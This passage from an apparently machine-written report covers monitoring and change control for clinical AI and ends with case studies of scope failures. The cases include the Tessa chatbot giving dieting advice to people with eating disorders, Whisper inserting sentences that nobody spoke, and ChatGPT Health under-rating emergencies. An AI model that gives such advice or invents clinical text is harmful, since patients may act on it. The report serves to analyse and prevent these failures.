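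The study does not propose a flag rate that should trigger action. A rate of 20% would mean more than 10,000 flagged drafts a week, which would take about 360 hours to review at two minutes each. The company could start with flags for diagnosis and prescribing, which together affected at most 1.3% of simulated notes with both controls on. That would be about 700 a week, few enough for a small team to review. TORTUS already has a suitable channel. When a note falls below a quality threshold, a designated clinical administrator can examine it for up to 14 days before the system deletes it.

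### Surveillance duties

Since June 2025, a new Part 4A of the UK device regulations has required manufacturers in Great Britain to monitor their devices more systematically, report trends and correct problems. Part 4A covers every class of device, so Tortus AI has these duties even though no approved body assessed its product.

MHRA acknowledges that the rules treat changes in performance as discrete and detectable, and that an identifiable incident usually triggers action. A scribe whose notes contain slightly more inference each month may never cause such an incident. The regulations also do not specify what a scribe's maker should measure, so one company could track unsupported text while another only counts complaints. Nobody would routinely compare the two, because approved bodies do not oversee surveillance of Class I products.

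Article 72 of the EU AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, they must also analyse the system's interactions with other AI systems. That would cover a hospital booking assistant that had begun forwarding questions to Kneeward. A device manufacturer can add this monitoring to the surveillance system it already runs under device law. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that manufacturers will get more time to meet the Act's obligations but will still have to comply with both the Act and device law.

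### Safe Summarisation and its change plan

When monitoring reveals a problem, the manufacturer usually has to change the product, which can cause new problems. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describes the permitted changes, how the manufacturer will make them safely, and their likely impact.

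NHS England wrote such a plan for Safe Summarisation, which turns the notes from a hospital stay into one structured summary. A language model first extracts word-for-word quotations from the notes, and ordinary software checks that they match the source. In further calls, the model turns the quotations into a summary and lists points for the clinician to check. The clinician accepts each part, edits it or has it rewritten from scratch.

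| Permitted change | What can trigger it | Acceptance check |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the foundation model | A technical fault, reduced support from the supplier, or a better model | No measure significantly worse; completeness and accuracy to source significantly better; no safety concern in a light clinical review |
| Edit a prompt | Feedback from users, a newly found risk, or a change in a supplier's component | Measures move as predicted |
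| Add reference material | Falling performance, or a new standard or term | Performance returns to its earlier level with no new problems |
| Change the monitoring or the amount of human oversight | New evaluation methods, or a period of testing or audit | Not tested, because the tool had no established users |

Each change also needs human approval, and MHRA reports that the plan blocks a change that misses its thresholds.

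NHS England tested the plan on synthetic notes. The most informative trial replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Beforehand, the team compared the two models' designs and noted that the newer one refuses less often. The team therefore recommended extra tests on notes about overdoses and self-harm, from which the newer model might extract passages that the older one had left out.

The new summaries were more complete and more concise but harder to read. The change failed the plan's criteria because readability became significantly worse and accuracy to source did not significantly improve. Accuracy may have had no room to improve, since it scored a perfect 1.0 throughout a separate test of 500 repeated runs. NHS England treats the result as a sign that the monitoring works and that people have to interpret it. Both points are fair, but a criterion provides little control if a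 team can reinterpret a failure after seeing the results. The team should have written down beforehand how much readability it would give up for completeness, and set a minimum for accuracy instead of requiring an improvement.

The completeness score also varied widely across repeated runs on the same notes, partly because the language model used as a judge had not been calibrated. NHS England doubted that this score was good enough and developed an alternative. Clinicians wrote 49 questions that a good summary should answer. A language model answers each question twice, once from the original notes and once from the summary, and software compares the two answers. If the notes contain an answer and the summary does not, that question scores zero, so the method catches omissions, which the TORTUS measure cannot. One weakness is that the comparison relies on similarity of meaning, and such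 methods can rate "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" as quite close.

Another trial introduced an invented illness, "disease X", halfway through a four-week period to test whether the monitoring would detect it. The monitoring missed it because the summarising model inferred what it needed from the surrounding sentences, and the judge had no information about the disease either. The scores fell only after the team removed symptoms and other context from the notes, which NHS England accepts was artificial. NHS England concludes that monitoring the incoming notes and getting quick feedback from users would work better. For Kneeward, that would mean watching for new words in patients' messages, such as the name of a new painkiller, instead of waiting for answer quality to fall.

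NHS England considers the plan plausible but unproven in live conditions. No real patients' notes were involved, and no clinicians used the tool under time pressure.

### Limits on a change plan

Many small changes can add up to a different product. Suppose Kneeward's classifier catches 97% of warning messages and its plan allows any update that loses no more than one percentage point. After three such updates it could be down to 94%, below the 95% its safety case requires, even though the plan allowed each update. The plan should therefore require the developer to compare each version with the one originally validated, as well as with the previous one. MHRA's case study report identifies cumulative change as a gap in current guidance.

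The permitted range of accuracy also has to be narrow enough to rule out a large drop in performance. Eye2Gene, another Airlock product, uses retinal scans to judge whether a patient has an inherited eye disease. Its makers reported an accuracy of 93% and proposed a plan that would allow anything from 70% to 98%. At the bottom of that range, the software would be wrong for 300 patients in 1,000 instead of 70, and the manufacturer could still update it without a new review. Workshop participants thought the plan needed much more detail, particularly about how the company would make decisions.

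Eye2Gene's makers also pointed out that genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40% of these cases. For those patients, nobody can tell whether the software named the right gene, so a fall in accuracy cannot reliably trigger action.

IMDRF has drafted principles for change plans. The Airlock's review found them a useful foundation but short of practical detail for AI devices.

The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 will give PCCPs a legal basis in Britain. According to MHRA's *Questionnaire on the Impacts of The Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), the aim is to reduce administrative work for regulators and manufacturers and to manage products better over their lives. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026) explains that an approved body would have to approve the plan before the manufacturer could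 use it.

The provisions do not apply to Class I devices. NHS England intends to certify Safe Summarisation as Class I, so the most fully developed British example of a change plan would fall outside the new rules. Latham & Watkins expect most medical software to stay in Class I, which would put many manufacturers in the same position. They can update a product without asking an approved body, so a plan would not spare them a review. They would still benefit from the discipline of writing one, although no approved body would read it.

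### When a change creates a new purpose

In the US, FDA can authorise a change plan along with the device. The plan can cover improvements to the device, but they must keep it within its intended use. Under such a plan, a company could retrain a retinopathy classifier to produce fewer false alarms, but could not extend it to detect glaucoma. For devices cleared through the 510(k) route without a plan, the manufacturer needs a new clearance for a major change to the intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

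British manufacturers must make a similar judgement with less precise guidance. MHRA's *Improving or updating medical devices after deployment* tells them to assess how significant each update is and consider whether to reapply for approval. If the intended purpose statement changes, any approved body involved must review it. The AI and Digital Regulations Service adds that the documentation may need reassessment if the change alters the original balance of risk and benefit.

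The 2026 regulations would make it harder for manufacturers to change a product's purpose through advertising alone. According to MHRA, manufacturers would have to keep their claims consistent with the stated intended purpose, and the agency could order them to remove or amend misleading material. A company that began advertising its AI scribe as improving diagnosis would have to withdraw the claim, or change the intended purpose and produce evidence for it.

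The size of a technical change is a poor guide to whether the purpose has changed. Replacing Kneeward's entire foundation model might not change its purpose. Adding a button for photographs of wounds would be quick, but the software would then be assessing wounds, which its statement excludes. Some important changes involve no new code. MHRA notes that DeepX AI's risk, and even its device class, might change if clinicians confirmed fewer of its results, even if the model stayed the same.

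Makers of AI products dislike how firmly the purpose statement limits a plan. Eye2Gene's makers call this limit a "glass ceiling" because a plan cannot extend the product to new patients or settings. They propose dividing the statement into tiers or modules. This could work if each tier or module had its own evidence, like the separate privileges suggested earlier for prescription renewals. Without that evidence, a manufacturer could claim the widest tier after testing only the narrowest.

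Hospitals can change a purpose too. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

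Suppose a hospital in Dublin buys a general chatbot for drafting letters, then writes a system prompt that makes it sort referrals by clinical urgency. If device law would require an outside body to assess a product with that purpose, the hospital could become the system's provider. It would then need its own risk management system, technical documentation and monitoring plan. One doctor pasting a referral into the chatbot and asking for an opinion probably doesn't change the system's purpose, but a hospital telling all its staff to do this may well change it.

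The original provider must normally cooperate with the new provider and give it the necessary information. It does not have to do so if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion in a scope statement can therefore leave a hospital with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them. Hospital staff should read the exclusions before they repurpose a system.

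### Products that are not devices

These rules apply only to medical devices, but other products can also drift in scope. Numan could give its health coach, Nu, a memory of each user's symptoms and blood results without changing the product's purpose statement. MHRA warns that personalisation and medical monitoring may be technically identical, and that regulators might not notice a shift from one to the other until a product was already in wide use.

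The agency makes manufacturers responsible for noticing when their product has acquired a medical purpose. It suggests that they periodically review how features work together, not just each addition by itself. Numan has part of what it would need to do this. Its classifier, Aegis, checks Nu's messages after they are sent, using the same criteria as the clinicians and coaches who review conversations. Device law doesn't require these checks.

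Members of the Airlock's expert committee supported ways to make good practice more consistent and visible, whatever a product's legal status. The MHRA recommends that the wider health system consider how to govern these products, but it cannot itself impose device duties on them. In England, the NHS clinical safety standards fill some of the gap for health IT that NHS organisations deploy. A hospital can fill more of it by contract, for example by requiring monthly figures on refusals and unsupported text, notice before the supplier changes the foundation model, and a right to suspend the product at once. People who download a wellness app at home have no such contract and depend on the company to notice drift and act on it.

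## Documented failures from gaps in scope

When a clinical AI system fails, the fault may lie in its performance, its scope or both. If a retinopathy classifier misses disease in exactly the patients and clinics that its statement names, it has performed badly, and better wording would not help. A scope gap is a mismatch between the statement and the product's behaviour, marketing or use. It can take four forms:

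- Missing: the statement omits a condition that affects safety.
- Vague: the statement mentions the condition in words that people can interpret differently.
- Exceeded: somebody sells or uses the product for a purpose outside the statement, or the software does something outside it.
- Changed: the product or its use changes, but nobody updates the statement and the evidence.

Several of the following cases combine these forms, and most document a risk to patients but no injury.

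### Tessa: from a script to generated answers

Tessa was a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered to the public. It was meant to deliver Body Positive, an interactive programme for preventing eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft designed the content and the company Cass operated the chatbot, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The version that researchers studied could send only prewritten replies. The developers told NPR that they chose this design because "A.I. isn't ready for this population", in a story carried by WYSU (2023).

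In 2022 Cass added a generative AI "enhanced question and answer feature" to Tessa, a chatbot for patients with eating disorders. In spring 2023, users began posting screenshots of its dieting advice. Tessa kept recommending calorie restriction even after a user mentioned having an eating disorder, according to a BBC report reposted in Patient Safety Learning's *USA* (2023). AusDoc's *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice* adds that Tessa told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and measure their body fat with calipers. In one exchange, it advised a user to limit processed and sugary foods. When the user asked whether this would help them lose weight, Tessa returned to the Body Positive material. Users had no obvious way to tell which answers the experts had written.

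NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May, less than a week after announcing plans to replace its helpline staff with the chatbot (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). None of these accounts documents an injury, although a psychologist told AusDoc that the advice could have made patients' symptoms worse.

The two organisations disagree about who approved the change. Cass's chief executive said the new feature was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the charity about the feature and that the charity would have refused it. Whichever account is right, the evidence for Tessa came from a version that could not have written the dieting advice.

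NEDA's chief executive also said that dieting advice "would never have been scripted into the chatbot" by the eating disorder experts (Michigan Public, 2023). This is probably true and helps to explain the failure. As long as Tessa could send only approved text, the script kept it within scope, and the chatbot did not need a separate rule against dieting advice. Once it could write its own answers, it needed that rule, a guardrail to enforce it and tests to check the guardrail. Asking the new version a few questions about losing weight might well have exposed the problem before release.

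Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders in people who might develop them, whereas people who contact an eating disorders helpline are often already ill. When the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) closed its helpline and directed people to other resources, including Tessa, it probably sent the chatbot more of the users at greatest risk. Restoring the old script would have stopped the dieting advice, but it would not have made Tessa a service for people in crisis.

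NEDA apparently already believed that Tessa was scripted, so a clearer statement of purpose would not have been enough. The charity needed a contract requiring its approval for any new function, and software that compared every outgoing message with the approved list.

### Epic's sepsis model: an unclear target

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, includes a sepsis risk score in its software. Hundreds of US hospitals have used the score to identify patients who may need urgent treatment.

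In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's information sheet gave a figure of at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

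Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and starts antibiotics, and the patient's risk score rises at four o'clock. The score would count as correct when checked against the billing code, even though it rose too late to warn the doctor.

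"Predicts sepsis" is too vague for a scope statement. A hospital needs to know which definition of sepsis the developer used, how far ahead the score should warn staff, and whether the tests counted alarms raised after treatment had started. With that information, a hospital could have seen that Epic's figure did not measure what it cared about.

The model's performance also depended heavily on the setting. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, although every hospital had received the same fixed formula. A hospital therefore could not have predicted how well the model would perform on its own wards from a single figure on an information sheet.

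Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version, unlike the first, learns from each hospital's own data and uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, as its target.

The results improved but still varied. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also found a heavy burden of alerts, only a low share of which were correct. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

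A model can have a good AUC that doesn't measure what clinicians need to know. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many studies judge dynamic prediction models once per patient, for example by the highest prediction. A nurse, however, has to decide how to respond to the current score. A hospital that wants timely warnings should therefore also ask how accurate the individual predictions are.

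Epic's sepsis model had a vague target and performed poorly. A clearer definition of the target would have helped hospitals choose and test the product, but the first version would still have missed the same patients. The 2021 study did not establish how many patients were harmed, because doctors may have recognised sepsis in many of the missed patients without the software.

### iRhythm: a heart monitor that stopped reporting

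The case with the most serious consequences involves the Zio AT, a patch that records a patient's heartbeat. Its software detects abnormal rhythms and transmits them to a monitoring centre. The FDA had cleared the system for long-term monitoring of adults who did not need results in real time, and its indications excluded critical care patients.

iRhythm nevertheless marketed the Zio AT for "high-risk patients" and "near real-time monitoring", according to FDA's *iRhythm Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 643474* (2023), a warning letter. A high-risk patient may need prompt treatment for a dangerous rhythm, so a delay that is acceptable for the cleared population could be fatal for this one.

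The instructions also didn't say that each patch could transmit only 100 events reported by the patient and 500 detected by the software. Once it reached either limit, it sent no more events of that type, and doctors might not learn of a dangerous rhythm until the final report. Patients with the most abnormal rhythms would tend to lose this protection first. A patient with 50 detected events a day would reach the 500-event limit in ten days.

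iRhythm had not told doctors or patients that the limit existed. A small alert appeared on the doctor's report when a patch was close to the limit, but nothing explained what it meant or what to do. In a separate problem, nobody could read a patient's data until the patient's registration was complete. iRhythm had known about this since 2017, and FDA's inspectors confirmed 39 examples.

Customers had complained about the transmission limit since at least 2019. FDA found that these complaints involved two deaths, as well as significant abnormal rhythms that had not been reported to a doctor. It also criticised iRhythm for reporting two deaths about 11 and 13 months after learning of them. Companies have 30 days to report any death to which a device may have contributed. The letter does not establish that the limit caused either death.

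iRhythm argued that the limit was part of the design and not a fault. FDA replied that patients were supposed to reach it only rarely, so it became a fault when they reached it more often than expected. The agency's position is the stronger one, because a limit that is safe when rare can be dangerous when common. A manufacturer should state how often it expects users to reach such a limit and investigate if the real figure is higher.

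iRhythm offered to remove "high-risk" from its marketing and change "near real-time monitoring" to "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected this because the new phrase still implied that the device was suitable for high-risk patients, and it wanted a new application for clearance. It also wanted one for hardware changes and for a 2019 adjustment to the detection algorithm, which iRhythm had made without asking the agency.

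Before the warning letter, iRhythm had begun a recall to tell doctors about the registration problem. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0183-2023* describes a labelling update that covers this problem and the transmission limits. FDA put the recall in Class II, the middle of its three levels of seriousness. iRhythm also reviewed 999,328 complaints and sent FDA 13 further reports as a result, and it told investors it would work to address the agency's concerns, according to MassDevice.

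A better statement of the limit would have prevented some of the risk, because a doctor who knew about it could have chosen a different monitor or replaced the patch in time. But patients would still have depended on a busy doctor noticing an alert. A safer design would raise the limit, or treat reaching it as an urgent event that somebody at the monitoring centre has to resolve.

### Exer and SeniorLife: claims beyond an exemption

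Exer Labs sold Exer Scan, which uses AI to analyse how people move. The company relied on an exemption that lets manufacturers sell exercise-measuring equipment without FDA clearance. Such equipment might measure how far a patient can bend a knee during rehabilitation.

Exer went much further on its website, where it invited doctors to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK Disorders" (disorders of the muscles, bones and joints) and offered screening for patients with Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy. In *Exer Labs, Inc. MARCS-CMS 699218* (2025), FDA told the company that these were new intended uses that the exemption did not cover.

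An inspection in October 2024 found that Exer had no procedures for controlling the product's design, handling complaints or correcting faults. The company replied in November with plans to create them by March 2025. FDA considered parts of this response inadequate and said it could not yet judge the rest. It asked Exer to stop selling the product for the uses in question and said it would need to inspect the company again.

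The letter reports no injured patients, but this is only weak reassurance, because a company with no complaint procedure may not notice when its product harms someone.

FDA sent a similar letter to SeniorLife Technologies six months later (FDA, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc. MARCS-CMS 707021*, 2025). The company marketed its mobile app to screen for and "pre-diagnose" conditions that affect movement and thinking, including Alzheimer's disease, and relied on the same exemption (Covington, 2025).

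In both cases the permitted purpose was clear and the marketing contradicted it, so rewriting the purpose would not have helped. Someone at each company needed to check every advertisement against the permitted purpose, then either withdraw any claim that contradicted it or gather the evidence and apply for clearance. Evidence that a camera measures knee movement accurately does not show that software can recognise Parkinson's disease, even if both functions use the same video.

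### WHOOP: a disclaimer and a change of policy

WHOOP and its regulator disagreed about the purpose of a feature on the company's wristband. The feature, added in May 2025, estimates the wearer's blood pressure every day. According to The FDA Group, WHOOP's announcement included a disclaimer that the feature was "not a medical device and cannot diagnose or manage medical conditions".

In its July 2025 warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755*, FDA decided that the disclaimer for WHOOP's blood pressure feature did not outweigh the feature's design. A gauge showed each reading in green, yellow or orange to indicate a target range. FDA also had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor high blood pressure, which suggested that the disclaimer was not working.

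FDA was concerned that a falsely low estimate could reassure someone with high blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms. If a doctor then measured a high value, doctor and patient might both attribute it to nerves at the clinic, and the patient could go without treatment. FDA did not allege that the estimates were inaccurate or that anyone had been harmed.

WHOOP maintained that it was selling a wellness feature and told FDA it would continue. It accused the agency of "overstepping its authority", according to Newsio's *Whoop says FDA is ‘overstepping its authority’* (2025). In *Blood Pressure Rising*, the specialist lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) called FDA's approach aggressive and noted that the US health secretary had just encouraged all Americans to use wearables. According to SGB Media, WHOOP said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions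 and checked the results against clinical readings.

FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. FDA's *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026) gives two reasons for not enforcing the device rules: WHOOP had changed the feature and its labelling, and the agency's January 2026 wellness policy now allowed some products of this kind. The decision covers only the modified feature. FDA did not describe the modifications, so other companies cannot tell how much they mattered compared with the new policy.

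The policy change affected WHOOP's legal position but not the clinical risk. If a falsely low reading could have misled a wearer in July 2025, it could still do so in June 2026, unless WHOOP's modifications made that less likely. A developer should therefore keep such a hazard in its log even after a regulator stops enforcing the rules.

### Whisper: a warning that did not travel

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, with a warning against using it in high-risk settings, but the company Nabla built a medical transcription tool on it. In October 2024, news outlets reported that clinicians in many health systems were using the tool. They also reported research in which Whisper had inserted whole sentences that nobody had spoken, some about imaginary medical treatments. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was working on it.

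The reports did not identify any patient injured by such an error, but errors would have been hard to find because Nabla's tool deleted the original recordings. A clinician who doubted a sentence could rely only on memory. Checking the sentence against the transcript, as in the TORTUS study, would not help because the transcript would already contain the invented sentence.

OpenAI had specified an exclusion for Whisper, and a downstream product violated it. Anyone can download Whisper and run it without an OpenAI account, so OpenAI could do little to enforce the warning, and a stronger one would probably have made little difference.

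The developer of a finished product can still reasonably use a general component for something its maker advises against, provided that the developer gathers its own evidence. The developer should copy every supplier warning into the hazard log and record how it has dealt with each one. For a medical transcription tool, one control would be to keep the audio until the clinician has approved the note. Keeping the audio reduces privacy, so the specification should also say when the software deletes it.

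### ChatGPT Health: emergencies in a tool "not intended for diagnosis"

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section of ChatGPT that can connect to a user's medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and says that physicians helped to shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician".

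Telling people how urgently to seek care is very close to triage, so excluding diagnosis, as the announcement does, leaves it unclear whether users can rely on the product in an emergency. The announcement also does not list the symptoms for which the product must always advise seeking emergency care.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product's triage advice on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex, or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. Three physicians had set the correct answer for each case on a four-level scale: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

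Among the cases with a single correct answer, ChatGPT Health was most accurate for those of intermediate urgency. It was right in 93% of responses for patients who could wait weeks to see a doctor, but in 35% for patients who could stay at home and 48% for emergencies. In the other 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 responses came from only four written cases of either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health never recommended care that was too slow. The 52% error rate therefore does not estimate how often it misses emergencies in general.

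OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it had built the product for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access. But Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the product had reached millions.

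The objection about follow-up questions has some support. The researchers had required a single-letter answer and told ChatGPT Health not to ask any questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four emergency cases and changed the format.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Rated less urgent than "emergency department now" |
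|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

With the patient-style wording, every free-text answer that missed the top level was classified as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood test result was high. The four-level scale has no level for that advice. The physician who reviewed a sample also disagreed with the benchmark answer that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

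Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. They had argued in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment.

Their work is a good reason not to quote 52% as a failure rate for patients, but it does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Advice to go to hospital if a ketone test is high helps only people who have the test at home and read to the end of the answer. A fair test would let the model ask questions and give it scripted replies, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, and then check whether it sends the patient to hospital in time.

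The criticism also does not explain why the banner offering a suicide crisis line appeared inconsistently. In one case, a 27-year-old said they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood results. The question format was the same both times, so it cannot explain the difference. Across 14 written cases about suicidal thoughts, only four triggered the banner.

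The guardrail performed badly at a task within its scope. Developers can test for this kind of fault by adding irrelevant details, such as a normal thyroid result, to every crisis message and checking that the response stays the same.

Newer models may do better at triage. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was too slow in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. With only 50 responses, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%. The study tested general-purpose chatbots, so its results do not transfer directly to ChatGPT Health.

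A developer cannot rely on a model's stated confidence to catch its errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent, stating high confidence every time.

A better statement for ChatGPT Health would first settle whether triage is part of its purpose. If it is, the asthma results suggest that the product may perform poorly within its scope. If it is not, the product itself needs a reliable way to recognise an emergency and direct the user to human help, because people will describe emergencies to it regardless of any statement on the launch page.

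### Cases by type of gap

| Case | Type of gap | What went wrong | Documented harm | Would a better statement have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Changed | The vendor added generated answers to a scripted programme, and the charity directed helpline users to it | Harmful advice; no confirmed injury | No. It also needed control over changes and a check on outgoing messages |
| Epic sepsis model, first version | Vague, with poor performance | Epic and outside researchers defined sepsis and its timing differently | Missed cases and false alarms; effect on patients not measured | No. It would have helped hospitals to judge the model but not made it more accurate |
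| iRhythm Zio AT | Exceeded, missing and changed | Marketing to high-risk patients, an undisclosed transmission limit, and changes without clearance | Complaints included two deaths; cause not established | Partly. Doctors could have planned for the limit, but the design also needed to change |
| Exer Scan and SeniorLife.AI | Exceeded | Claims to screen for or diagnose disease under an exemption for measuring exercise | None reported | No. The permitted purpose was already clear |
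| WHOOP blood pressure feature | Exceeded, according to FDA in 2025; WHOOP disagreed | A wellness disclaimer accompanied a feature that FDA considered diagnostic | None reported | No. FDA had evidence that users were already disregarding the disclaimer |
| Medical transcription built on Whisper | Exceeded | A developer used a component in a setting its maker had warned against | Invented text in research; no identified injury | No. The warning existed, but nothing enforced it |
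| ChatGPT Health | Vague, with possible poor performance | The stated purpose excluded diagnosis but left its role in emergencies unclear | Errors in written test cases only | No. The product also has to recognise emergencies reliably |
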